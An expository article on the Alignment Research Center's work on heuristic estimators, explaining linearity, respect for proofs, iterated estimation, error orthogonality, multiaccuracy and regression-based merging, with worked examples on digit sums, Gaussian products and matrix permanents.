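# A law of iterated expectations for heuristic estimators: the Alignment Research Center's coherence problem

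## What a heuristic estimator is and what is asked of it

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the expression's value. The arguments need not be proofs. Mathematicians often have good reason to expect an answer they cannot prove. For example, they can use the known density of primes to estimate how many lie in some range without testing any of the numbers in it. A heuristic argument like this supports an estimate, which a later argument may revise. Heuristic arguments lack the exact rules and checking programs that proofs have. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI alignment, wants an algorithm that weighs heuristic arguments as mechanically as a proof checker checks proofs, mainly in the hope of using it on neural networks.

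Nobody has found a heuristic estimator that accepts the arguments mathematicians find valid without also accepting spurious ones. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether this is possible in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and left the question open. Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Andrea Lincoln, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu built on that paper in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). Both papers focus mostly on formal properties that a good estimator should have. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on the second paper explains that formal properties let researchers try to prove or refute that a fast algorithm satisfies them, rather than ask vaguely what a reasonable estimator would do in particular cases.

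### A sum of twenty digits

Take the sixth digit after the decimal point of √101, of √102, and so on up to √120, and let Y be the sum of these twenty digits. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y that an estimator G returns from a set of arguments Π. With no arguments at all, each digit could as well be any of 0 to 9, which average 4.5, so G should return 20 × 4.5 = 90. (Strictly, as Christiano and colleagues note, G would probably need one short argument even here, to point out that there are twenty terms and that 4.5 is the sensible guess for each.)

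Now suppose G is given a proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which follows from 10.049875² < 101 < 10.049876². The 5 replaces one guess of 4.5, so the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4 brings it back to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. The corresponding digits of √103 and √104 are 1 and 9, which take the estimate to 86.5 and then to 91. After all twenty proofs, every digit is known and G returns exactly 78.

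The first proof was valid, but it moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from the true value of 78. ARC does not require every argument to improve the estimate. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2022 that valid arguments can push even an ideal reasoner the wrong way by chance, and that someone who picks arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed. An argument can also narrow down a digit without determining it. For example, an argument that only places √101 between 10.049875 and 10.049879 leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8 as candidates, which average 6.5, so G should then return 92.

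### What G does with an argument

G is most similar to a proof checker, which takes a formal statement and a purported proof and reports whether the proof holds. A proof checker gives no verdict on the statement until it receives a valid proof, but G always returns a number for the expression it is given. G also takes a set of arguments, because heuristic arguments can conflict. If Alice has a reason to think a claim is true and Bob has a reason to think it is false, G must combine the two, whereas a single proof would settle the claim.

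G does not search for arguments, just as a proof checker does not search for proofs, so its estimate is only as sophisticated as the arguments it is given. ARC requires G to return 2 for the constant 2, but does not even require it to return 4 for the expression 2 · 2 unless some argument carries out the multiplication.

An example from Neyman (2024) suggests why someone might want an estimator that may leave even two times two uncomputed. It comes from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis whose ninth chapter continues the 2022 project. A circuit reads three positive integers a, b and c, and outputs 1 when max(a, b) = max(b, c). This happens whenever b is the largest, roughly a third of the time, and also in the rare case that a equals c. If G is given only the argument about b, Neyman wants its estimate to be close to 0 for an input where a equals c and b is smaller. Running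 the circuit on that input would give 1, but the argument about b does not cover it. The estimate then shows how much of the circuit's behaviour the supplied arguments explain, which it would not do if the estimator also made its own calculations.

G also resembles a conditional expectation. E[X | A], the average of X over the outcomes in which A occurs, is the best guess of someone who knows only that A occurred. G(Y | Π) should be the best guess of someone who has done only the computations in Π. The likeness is imperfect because a random variable X varies from one outcome to another, while the sum of the twenty digits is always 78, so the estimate of 90 is not an average over possible outcomes. The 2024 paper dropped the earlier notation, an E with a tilde, partly so that readers would not mistake G for an ordinary expected value.

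The 90 describes a state of knowledge. ARC relies on the subjectivist view of probability, in which a probability is an observer's degree of confidence. Suppose a mint picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and flips it. An observer who knows only this procedure gives heads a probability of 1/2. Another who knows p gives it p, and a third who saw the coin land gives it 0 or 1. None of them is mistaken, because each knows something different. This view also applies to fixed mathematical facts when computing them takes effort. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a smart gambler with limited computing power who gives the trillionth digit of π a 50 percent chance of being even. G would be the procedure that turns such a state of knowledge, written formally as Π, into a number.

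### Independence until an argument shows otherwise

G needs defaults to return a number before the arguments determine the answer. The most important is the presumption of independence, under which G treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows that they are related, and so estimates E[XY] as E[X] · E[Y]. Christiano and colleagues took this principle, and the example of twin primes, from the mathematician Terence Tao.

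Twin primes are pairs of primes x and x + 2. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. Calculating how often both are prime is extremely hard, but if we assume the two events are independent, the probability is about 1/(ln N)², which predicts about N/(ln N)² twin pairs up to N.

Further arguments then correct the default estimate. Around e¹⁰⁰ about one number in a hundred is prime, so, in Neyman's version of the example, the default chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is 0.01 percent. But a prime of that size is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 0.02 percent. A large prime x is also not a multiple of 3, which makes x + 2 more likely to be a multiple of 3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4, giving 0.015 percent. The corrections for 5, 7 and later primes get smaller and smaller, and all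 the known corrections together put the estimate about 30 percent above the default. Without a proof, nobody can rule out a further consideration that changes the estimate completely.

The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 again predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probabilities that come out of a heuristic argument therefore measure only the uncertainty from chance, and leave out the possibility that the argument has missed a relation.

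### Two properties, and an algorithm that has both

The 2022 paper lists six properties that an estimator should have. It should return constants correctly and use the presumption of independence. Repeating or reordering arguments, or adding an irrelevant one, should not change its estimate. It should also be linear and respect proofs, the two properties that have held up best in ARC's later work. The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they could state the presumption of independence and the condition on irrelevant arguments only informally.

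Linearity means that estimates add up as the quantities themselves do. For all expressions X and Y, all numbers a and b, and every set of arguments Π,

G(aX + bY | Π) = a · G(X | Π) + b · G(Y | Π).

Respect for proofs means that anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument π such that G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π. Adding further arguments to Π, however misleading, therefore cannot make the estimate negative.

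Christiano and colleagues use a deliberately bad estimator to show that linearity is not automatic. It returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The product AB then lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2. The same holds for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four estimates add up to 2, but the four products provably add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the others equal 0. The presumption of independence would have given 1/4 for each.

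Linearity and respect for proofs are compatible, at least for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that turn a string of bits into a single 0 or 1. The quantity to estimate is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit outputs 1. Neyman gives an algorithm that has both properties and whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of its input. It works as follows:

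1. Go through the arguments and collect every valid proof of a linear constraint, such as a proof that one circuit outputs 1 at least as often as another.
2. Add the constraints that must hold between versions of the same circuit. For instance, the fraction for a circuit is the average of its fractions with the first input bit fixed at 0 and at 1.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to find a set of estimates that satisfies the whole list.
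4. Extend those estimates to the circuit in question, by fitting a simple additive model of how the underlying circuit behaves on individual inputs.

This is a real result, but the estimator is unsatisfying. Usually many sets of estimates satisfy the constraints, and step 3 returns whichever one the method happens to reach. Neyman shows that taking the centre of mass of all the permitted sets instead makes the estimates sensitive to uninformative arguments. Given three circuits and no information about them, the centre of mass correctly puts each at 1/2. Suppose we then add a fourth circuit that outputs 1 exactly when the other three all do, along with the linear constraints that tie its fraction to theirs. These constraints hold whatever the three circuits are, so they carry no information about any of them, yet the estimate for the first circuit rises from 1/2 to 14/25. This happens because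 high fractions for the three leave more room for the fourth to vary, which pulls the centre of mass towards high fractions. Christiano and colleagues count this sensitivity among the many drawbacks of the linear-programming approach.

The algorithm can also return fractions below 0 or above 1, and there is probably no general fix. Neyman proves that no polynomial-time estimator can combine linearity and respect for proofs with estimates that stay between 0 and 1, unless P = PP, which would make it easy to count the solutions of a logical formula. The argument builds one large circuit that takes as input a formula of a certain shape and a candidate solution. It gives the estimator a proof of the circuit's average output and a short list of proofs that the output is 0 whenever the candidate violates a given clause. If estimates must stay between 0 and 1, the lower bound and linearity force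 the estimate to 0 on every input that violates a clause, and the upper bound and the known average then force it to 1 on all other inputs. G would therefore be exactly right on every input, and by linearity it could count solutions exactly.

So linearity and respect for proofs still allow clearly unreasonable estimators, and one natural way of strengthening these conditions is too strict. ARC looked in probability theory for another property, one that a fast algorithm could satisfy but that would exclude behaviour like the drift to 14/25.

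### Errors that nobody could have foreseen

The law of iterated expectations concerns an observer who is about to learn more. Let H′ stand for what the observer has learned so far and H for that plus something extra. For any random variable Y with a finite expectation, the law states that

E[ E[Y | H] | H′ ] = E[Y | H′].

The expected value of the better-informed estimate is the present estimate.

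If the coin from the mint, whose bias is unknown, has landed heads once, the usual Bayesian calculation gives a probability of 2/3 for heads on the next flip. A second head would raise this estimate to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The observer gives these two outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the expected value of the next estimate is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as the present estimate. The rise is twice as likely as the fall but half as large, so the two cancel.

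For a Bayesian reasoner, who holds probabilities and updates them on evidence by Bayes' rule, this is the martingale property. The reasoner's current estimate equals their expected future estimate, because if they expected the next piece of evidence to raise their estimate on average, they would already have a reason to raise it.

Christiano and colleagues apply this idea to G as the principle of unpredictable errors: a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. G can be wrong without violating the principle. In the digit example, the first estimate was too high by 12, but nothing available at the start pointed to an error in either direction. An estimator that guessed 5 for every unknown digit would violate it. Its estimate would start at 100, and each proof of a digit could be expected to lower it by half a point, so the estimate should have been lower from the start.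 The centre-of-mass estimator also seems to violate the principle, because the constraints on the fourth circuit hold for any three circuits, and anyone can work out that the estimate will move to 14/25 before supplying them.

The principle is still informal. The coin's observer has a probability for each outcome of the next flip, but G has only a list of arguments and an expression with one fixed value. A formal version must therefore first define "predict", either as a further estimate by G itself or as an average over many similar expressions.

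## Two ways to state that errors should be unpredictable

Christiano and colleagues begin with the version in which G predicts its own errors. G can do this because it is a program, which makes "the number that G returns for Y given Π" a mathematical expression that G can estimate like any other.

### Iterated estimation

An estimator has the iterated estimation property if, for every expression Y and all sets of arguments Π and Π′ with Π′ ⊆ Π,

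G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G uses the larger set of arguments, and the outer G uses only the smaller set. The outer G's estimate of the inner result must equal its estimate of Y. This is the law of iterated expectations with sets of arguments in place of H and H′.

In the digit example, let Π′ contain only the proof about √101, and let Π contain the proof about √102 as well. Given only Π′, G estimates the sum at 90.5. Iterated estimation requires G, given only Π′, to estimate G(Y | Π) at 90.5 too. The true value of G(Y | Π) is 90, because the digit of √102 is 4. G's forecast is therefore off by 0.5, but G could not have predicted the direction of the error from Π′.

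ARC does not want the outer G to return 90 by using the proof about √102, even though that proof appears in full inside the expression G estimates. G is meant to use only the arguments supplied to it, and combining arguments is difficult in general.

If Π′ and Π are the same set, the property requires only that G estimate its own current output correctly. Given linearity, this is equivalent to G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0, the simplest form of the idea. The property constrains G's estimates of what its output would be given new arguments only when Π is larger than Π′.

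### Error orthogonality

An error can average out to zero and still follow a pattern. For example, G's estimate of Y might tend to be too low whenever its estimate of some other quantity X is high, and too high whenever that estimate is low. Anyone who noticed this could use the estimate of X to correct the estimate of Y. Error orthogonality rules out such patterns. It requires that, for all expressions X and Y and all sets of arguments Π, Π1 and Π2 with Π1, Π2 ⊆ Π,

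G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π1) | Π2 ) = 0.

Here G estimates Y from the arguments in Π, and X from the arguments in Π1. The outer G uses the arguments in Π2 to estimate the product of the error in the first estimate and the estimate of X.

The model for this is a fact about conditional expectations that has no standard name, and that Christiano and colleagues call the projection law. If X and Y are random variables whose squares have finite expectations, and H contains everything in H′, then

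E[ (Y − E[Y | H]) · E[X | H] | H′ ] = 0.

Given the information H, the value of E[X | H] is known, so it is a constant. The error Y − E[Y | H] averages zero given H, and multiplying it by a constant doesn't change that. Averaging again over the possibilities that H′ leaves open still gives zero. The name comes from geometry. E[Y | H] is the projection of Y onto the space of variables that H determines, and the error is at right angles to that space. Setting X = 1 gives the law of iterated expectations.

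To see how error orthogonality works for G, let X be the sixth decimal digit of √101 and let π be the proof that this digit is 5. Let S be the sum of the other nineteen digits, which G estimates at 85.5 by default.

Suppose that both inner estimates use π, while the outer G has no arguments. An observer in the outer G's position does not know the digit X, but can see that both inner estimates will include it. The estimate of Y will be X + 85.5, with error S − 85.5, and the estimate of X will be X itself. The observer therefore must estimate (S − 85.5) · X. Nothing suggests that S and X are related, so the answer is 0 × 4.5 = 0, as the property requires.

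The conditions on the subsets matter. If only the outer G has π, it estimates Y at 90.5, while the inner estimates are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X. The outer G therefore expects an error of 0.5 in the inner estimate of Y and puts the product at 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. An observer with more information can foresee the errors of one with less, so this result is not a fault in G.

If only the estimate of X uses π, the estimate of Y is 90, and the outer G has to estimate (Y − 90) · X, which equals (X − 4.5) · X + (S − 85.5) · X. The term with S contributes 0, as before. The other term contributes the variance of a digit equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which is 28.5 − 20.25 = 8.25. (Christiano and colleagues say only that the result is positive.) A high first digit is a sign that 90 is too low. The best correction is to add X − 4.5 to the estimate. This gives X + 85.5, which is what G would have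 returned for Y if it had used π.

Error orthogonality is reasonable when the subset conditions hold. If the result were not zero, adding some multiple of G(X | Π1) would improve the estimate of Y. But if Π includes Π1, G could already have made that improvement.

Christiano and colleagues also mention a related property, pulling out known factors, which Neyman had discussed earlier along with iterated estimation. For Π′ ⊆ Π, it requires

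G( G(X | Π′) · Y | Π ) = G(X | Π′) · G(Y | Π).

If both sets contain only π, the estimate of G(X | π) · Y must be 5 × 90.5 = 452.5. In probability theory, the matching rule lets us treat E[X | H] as a constant once H is known. This is the main step in proving the projection law.

Some implications between these properties hold for conditional expectations but not automatically for G. For instance, setting X = 1 in error orthogonality does not give iterated estimation without further assumptions. The factor G(1 | Π1) always equals 1, but G takes it as input in the form of an expression that contains a program. Linearity and the rule about constants do not guarantee that G treats multiplication by that expression as multiplication by 1.

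### Special cases and self-reference

ARC wanted these properties to guide the search for a good estimator. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the properties can do this as stated, because both concern G's estimates of its own output.

An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation through a special case. It would first check whether its input has the form G(Y | Π), where Π includes the arguments Π′ it was given, and if so return G(Y | Π′). The equation would then hold by construction, but the estimator would treat all other expressions as before. For example, the centre-of-mass estimator's estimate for a circuit moves from 1/2 to 14/25 when it receives uninformative constraints. With the special case added, it would estimate its later estimate as 1/2, as iterated estimation requires, but the later estimate would still be 14/25.

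ARC wants G to satisfy the property as a result of how it treats expressions in general. Christiano and colleagues compare this with a proof checker V. Write V(x, π) = 1 if V accepts π as a proof of the statement x, and V(x, π) = 0 if it rejects π. Consider the statement "if V(x, π) = 1, then x", which says that V makes no mistake in this one case. It always has a proof:

- If V accepts π, then π really does prove x, and so it proves the whole statement.
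- If V rejects π, a step-by-step record of V's run proves that V(x, π) = 0. The "if" part is then false, which makes the statement true.

V should therefore accept a proof of this kind, but only after checking it line by line, as it would any other proof. A programmer who added a rule to approve all statements of this form would have misunderstood what a proof checker is for.

It is an open question whether special-casing still works once G must also be linear and respect proofs. Suppose Π′ contains a proof that G(Y | Π) is exactly 90. Linearity and respect for proofs then force G to estimate G(Y | Π) at 90, but the patch returns G(Y | Π′), which could be some other number. To avoid the contradiction, G would have to change its estimate of Y to 90 as soon as it received the proof. The principle of unpredictable errors recommends the same change, so in such cases the properties together would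 make G follow the principle. But nobody has shown how often such cases arise, or that a cleverer patch could not avoid the contradiction.

Self-reference also makes the properties hard to use. The rule about constants is easy to test on a proposed estimator, but iterated estimation and error orthogonality provide no such test. Even the simplest equation that follows from them includes G's own code, which we don't have while we are still looking for G. In the digit example, both sides came to 90.5 only because the default of 4.5 per digit had already determined what G should return. An estimator that returned 70 on both sides would also satisfy the equation.

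### What logical inductors achieve

An algorithm that provably predicts no drift in its own estimates already exists, though it solves a different problem. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) constructed an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day as a slow deductive process supplies theorems. They treat each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Roughly, the algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no trader who uses a polynomial-time strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

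Many properties follow from this one criterion. Write E_n(X) for the inductor's expectation of a quantity X on day n, and let f(n) be some later day. For any efficiently computable sequence of quantities X_n between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n( E_f(n)(X_n) ),

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. This is their theorem on expected future expectations. Its counterpart for probabilities, the theorem of no expected net update, says that today's probability for a sentence approaches today's expectation of its later probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which also covers logical induction, explains this as not expecting future beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction.

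There is also a close relative of error orthogonality. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends in a suitable way on the prices up to day f(n). Then

E_n( X_n · w ) ≈ E_n( E_f(n)(X_n) · w ).

Moving all the formula's terms to one side shows that the inductor expects no relation between its later error and the weight w. For example, if w is close to 1 when the later expectation is above 0.7 and close to 0 otherwise, the inductor does not expect its later estimates above 0.7 to be systematically too high.

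The weight has to vary continuously with the prices because the theorem can fail with a sharp cutoff. Consider the sentence "on day f(n), the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false. The inductor can deduce this today, so conditional on its later probability being at least 0.5, it now gives the sentence a probability near 0. It therefore correctly predicts an error by its future self. Continuous weights blur the threshold enough for the theorem to hold. Iterated estimation and error orthogonality are exact equations about all expressions, so sentences like this might be a problem for G too, if G's language can express them.

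These theorems describe long-run behaviour over sequences of questions, and give no guarantee about how good the inductor's expectation for one particular sum of twenty digits will be on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm has poor convergence bounds, uses its resources inefficiently, and is impractical.

ARC wants something else mainly because a logical inductor reasons inductively, rather than because of its speed. A logical inductor gives more weight to methods of prediction that have done well so far, whereas ARC wants G to weigh the content of an argument as soon as it is given one. As Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2022, a logical inductor given the heuristic argument for infinitely many twin primes would not automatically raise its probability for the conjecture. It would come to rely on such arguments only after many of them had predicted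 well. They add that mathematicians, too, trust heuristic arguments partly because of their record, and are still trying to say what makes one valid. A theory of induction may help in judging a proposed G, but it does not provide one.

### Averaging over many expressions

Iterated estimation also allows an estimator that the principle of unpredictable errors is meant to exclude. An estimator that guesses 5 for every unknown digit starts at 100. If it also guesses 5 for what the proof about √101 will show, it expects its next estimate to be 5 + 19 × 5 = 100. The equation holds because the estimator makes the same mistake about its future estimates as about the digits, so only a comparison with actual digits would reveal the bias.

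ARC's alternative makes this kind of comparison. It replaces the outer G by an average over a probability distribution D of expressions similar to the one in question. Let f be an estimator that returns a number f(Y) for each expression Y, and let X be a predictor, meaning some other number that one can compute from the expression. Then f is accurate with respect to X, or X-accurate, if

E[ (Y − f(Y)) · X ] = 0,

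where the average is over expressions from D. Some cases have their own names:

- **1-accuracy** is the case X = 1. It says that f is right on average.
- **Self-accuracy** is the case X = f(Y). It says that the error averages zero when multiplied by the estimate itself.
- **Multiaccuracy** with respect to a set of predictors means accuracy with respect to each of them. The term comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes a predictor that looks unbiased to a given set of statistical tests.

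If the sums in D have digits that are evenly spread from 0 to 9, the estimator that guesses 5 has an average error of −10, so it is not 1-accurate.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the definitions with expressions of the form Y = 2a + 3b, where D draws a and b independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The estimator 3b leaves out the first term, so its error is 2a. This averages zero, which makes 3b 1-accurate. The error times the estimate is 2a · 3b = 6ab, which also averages zero because a and b are independent, so 3b is self-accurate. But the error times a is 2a², which averages 2, so 3b is not accurate with respect to a. The same arithmetic works for other estimators of Y:

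| Estimator | Average error | Average of error × a | Average of error × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2a + 3b + 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4a + 6b | 0 | −2 | −26 |

An estimator can pass all three tests and still be far from the truth. The estimator 2a passes them although it ignores b, which contributes more to the sum than a does. Accuracy with respect to X guarantees that adding any nonzero multiple of X to f would increase the average squared error. When an estimator fails the test, the best multiple to add is the average of error × X divided by the average of X². For 3b and the predictor a, this is 2/1 = 2, and adding 2a gives exactly Y. The same formula improves an estimator that fails self-accuracy by rescaling it. For 4a + 6b, which is twice too large, the formula gives −1/2, and adding that multiple of the estimator to itself halves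 it.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a multiaccurate estimator cannot be improved by adding any linear combination of its predictors. This links multiaccuracy to ordinary least-squares regression, the standard way to find the linear combination of predictors closest to a target. The regression estimate is always self-accurate and multiaccurate with respect to its predictors, and no other linear combination of them is multiaccurate.

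To apply all this to G, ARC has to change what an argument is. A proof about √101 is of no use for an expression that contains other roots. So an argument becomes a program that G runs on whichever expression it receives. G is then X-accurate if some short set of arguments makes its estimates X-accurate, and if they remain so whatever further arguments G receives. "Short" limits the running time of these arguments to a polynomial in the time it takes to compute X, since otherwise they could simply make G compute Y exactly. G is self-accurate if, for all Π′ ⊆ Π,

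E[ (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(Y | Π′) ] = 0.

This closely resembles error orthogonality, just as 1-accuracy resembles iterated estimation. But the equations do not contain an estimate of an estimate, so, given a distribution, we can test whether a proposed G satisfies them without giving G its own code as input.

Multiaccuracy also bears on merging, which is how G should combine the estimates that several arguments support. Suppose that Y = a + b + c for three independent standard normals, that one argument supports the estimate a + b, and that another supports b + c. Each estimate is self-accurate, but their sum, a + 2b + c, counts b twice. Regressing Y on the two estimates gives each a coefficient of 2/3, so the merged estimate is (2a + 4b + 2c)/3. This reduces the average squared error from 1, for either estimate alone or for their sum, to 1/3. The coefficients depend on how much the two estimates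 overlap, measured by the average of (a + b)(b + c). Here that average is 1, because they share only b. To merge arguments by regression, G would have to find such overlaps for whatever arguments it receives.

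## Testing the average-error version on Gaussian products and matrix permanents

In principle, linear regression solves the merging problem. Suppose several arguments give estimates X₁, …, Xₘ of Y. Regressing Y on them over the distribution D gives a merged estimate β₁X₁ + … + βₘXₘ that is both multiaccurate and self-accurate. If G merges every set of arguments this way, each of its estimates is also accurate with respect to its estimates from smaller sets, so G as a whole is self-accurate.

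The coefficients solve one equation for each i:

β₁E[X₁Xᵢ] + … + βₘE[XₘXᵢ] = E[YXᵢ].

The averages E[XⱼXᵢ], which measure how far two estimates overlap, can be hard to compute. Drawing many expressions from D and taking the mean can be impractically slow. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which two arguments support the same estimate, a product of n independent standard normals. The true average is 1, but the variance of a single draw is 3ⁿ − 1. With n = 20, the standard deviation is about 59,000, so it takes billions of draws to estimate the average accurately. They looked for a better method on two problems.

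### Expected products of normal variables

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be jointly normal variables with mean zero, and suppose we know the covariance of every pair. Estimating the expected value of their product is one of the simplest estimation problems whose exact answer is infeasible to compute for large n. It also contains the main difficulty in estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies. Linearity of expectation handles the additions, but there is no equally simple rule for multiplications.

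A theorem that Isserlis published in 1918 gives the answer as a sum over pairings, which are ways of dividing the variables into pairs. Each pairing contributes the product of the covariances of its pairs. Writing Σᵢⱼ for the covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ, the formula for four variables is

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃.

Twenty variables have 654,729,075 pairings. The sum over pairings is the hafnian of the covariance matrix, and computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

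The natural predictors are partial sums, which include only some of the pairings. A partial sum can cover a huge number of pairings and still be easy to compute. For example, we can split the variables into groups of four and allow only pairings within a group. The sum then factors into a product of three-term sums, one per group. For n = 100, the 25 factors cover 3²⁵ pairings, about 850 billion. More generally, Christiano and colleagues allow any set of pairings that can be built up from single pairs using two operations. The first joins disjoint sets of pairings of the same variables, and the partial sums add. The second combines pairings of separate groups of variables, and the partial sums multiply.

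For D, they draw every covariance independently from a standard normal distribution. (The variances don't affect the answer, and can be made large enough to give a valid covariance matrix.) With four variables, call the three products in the formula a, b and c. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. Let the two predictors be a + b and a + c. Their overlap is 1 because they share one pairing, a. This is the earlier merging example with the letters changed, so regression again gives each predictor a coefficient of 2/3.

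The same holds for any two partial sums. If we multiply the products for two different pairings, some covariance appears only once. That covariance has mean zero and is independent of the others, so the result averages zero. Multiplying a pairing's product by itself gives a product of squares, which averages 1. So E[XⱼXᵢ] is the number of pairings that the two partial sums share. Every partial sum is also self-accurate, because its error consists entirely of pairings that it leaves out.

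### Counting shared pairings is hard

Suppose two partial sums cover s and t pairings and share k of them. The regression equations become

sβ₁ + kβ₂ = s and kβ₁ + tβ₂ = t.

The numbers s and t are easy to compute by following the steps that built each set, but Christiano and colleagues prove that computing k is #P-hard. Computing the regression coefficients is also hard, because anyone who had them could put them back into the equations and solve for k.

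The proof turns logical formulas into sets of pairings. Take a formula made of clauses with three terms each, such as "x or y or not z". Counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy every clause is a standard #P-hard problem. For each of the three places in each clause, the proof introduces four normal variables. Four variables can be paired in three ways, and the proof uses two of them, one to encode "true" and one to encode "false". It then builds two sets:

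- One set makes the same choice everywhere a given logical variable appears. It contains exactly one pairing for each assignment, whether or not the assignment satisfies the formula.
- The other set handles each clause separately and allows the seven combinations, out of eight, that make the clause true. It does not require a variable to have the same value in different clauses.

A pairing that belongs to both sets is a consistent assignment that satisfies every clause. For the formula "(x or y or z) and (not x or y or z)", the construction uses 24 normal variables. One set has 8 pairings and the other has 7 × 7 = 49. The sets share 6 pairings, because 2 of the 8 assignments don't satisfy the formula. An efficient method for counting shared pairings would therefore also count satisfying assignments, and nobody expects such a method to exist.

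Assuming #P-hard problems can't be solved efficiently, this theorem rules out only efficient merges of the form β₁X₁ + β₂X₂. Another function of the covariances might still be accurate with respect to both predictors and itself. But Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can take two such sets and produce a fast estimator that is right on average, accurate with respect to both partial sums, and self-accurate.

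They also state a stronger conjecture, that no polynomial-time heuristic estimator G is self-accurate and accurate with respect to every predictor of this kind. It is stronger because the arguments given to G could carry advice about how to merge them. They believe it because G would seem to need advice about every pair of predictors, which an argument written for one predictor can't supply. This reasoning makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it. Both conjectures appear to be still open.

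### Merging approximately

Perhaps exact accuracy was too much to ask. Christiano and colleagues call an estimator f approximately accurate with respect to X, with tolerance ε, if

(E[(Y − f)X])² ≤ ε² · E[X²] · E[f²].

The inequality means that the best correction to f by a multiple of X is small compared with f itself. The definition also requires approximate self-accuracy, because a very noisy f unrelated to both X and Y would otherwise pass. For such an f, E[f²] is huge, so the inequality holds easily, but f fails the test against itself.

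Counting shared pairings exactly is hard, but estimating the proportion is easy. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Count the pairings in each set.
2. For each two sets, draw pairings at random from the smaller one and check how many also belong to the larger.
3. Use these proportions to estimate the correlations between the predictors, and keep sampling until the estimates are good enough.
4. Run the regression with the estimated correlations.

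This method draws random pairings, which avoids the enormous variance that comes from drawing whole covariance matrices. With high probability, the result is approximately accurate with respect to every predictor and to itself.

The problem is in step 3, where the number of samples needed grows as 1/σ⁴. Here σ is the smallest singular value of the correlation matrix, which is small when the predictors are nearly redundant. For two predictors with a positive correlation r, σ is 1 − r. In the four-variable example r is 1/2, which causes no trouble. But if two sets have N pairings each and share all but one, σ is 1/N, and N can be exponentially large. With only two such predictors this hardly matters, because their plain average is almost accurate.

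The problem is real when there are many predictors, because an exact merge can need coefficients that are exponentially large in the number of predictors. Small mistakes about the overlaps then cause large errors in the merged estimate.

Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, is the usual remedy for nearly redundant predictors. Christiano and colleagues believe it would give approximate accuracy with respect to each predictor in polynomial time, whatever σ is, but they doubt that the result would be self-accurate. If the average of error × predictor is exactly zero for every predictor, it is also zero for any combination of them, but if those averages are only close to zero, large coefficients can make the average for a combination much larger. Whether an efficient approximate merge exists in general is an open question.

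### Three estimates of a permanent

The second problem concerns the permanent of an n × n matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of n entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s), it is ps + qr. The determinant, ps − qr, differs only in the signs of some products and is easy to compute even for large matrices, but Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-hard even when all entries are 0 or 1.

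There are n! products in the sum, so the permanent is n! times the average product. Three versions of the presumption of independence give three estimates of that average:

- The **row-sum estimate** picks one entry from each row independently, ignoring the rule about columns. It equals n! times the product of the row averages.
- The **column-sum estimate** does the same with columns.
- The **matrix-sum estimate** picks n entries from anywhere in the matrix. It equals n! times the nth power of the average entry.

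Here D draws every entry independently from a standard normal distribution, and the regression coefficients are easy to calculate. For n = 3 the merged estimate is

(41 · (row + column) − 14 · matrix) / 47.

The subtraction corrects for double counting, since the row and column estimates both reflect the overall size of the entries. The table compares this merge with the alternative, row × column / matrix, for four matrices of zeros and ones.

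| Rows of the matrix | Permanent | Row | Column | Matrix | Regression merge | Row × column / matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111, 111, 111 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8.68 | 6 |
| 111, 111, 100 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.82 | 3.23 | 1.89 |
| 110, 110, 001 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 0.77 |
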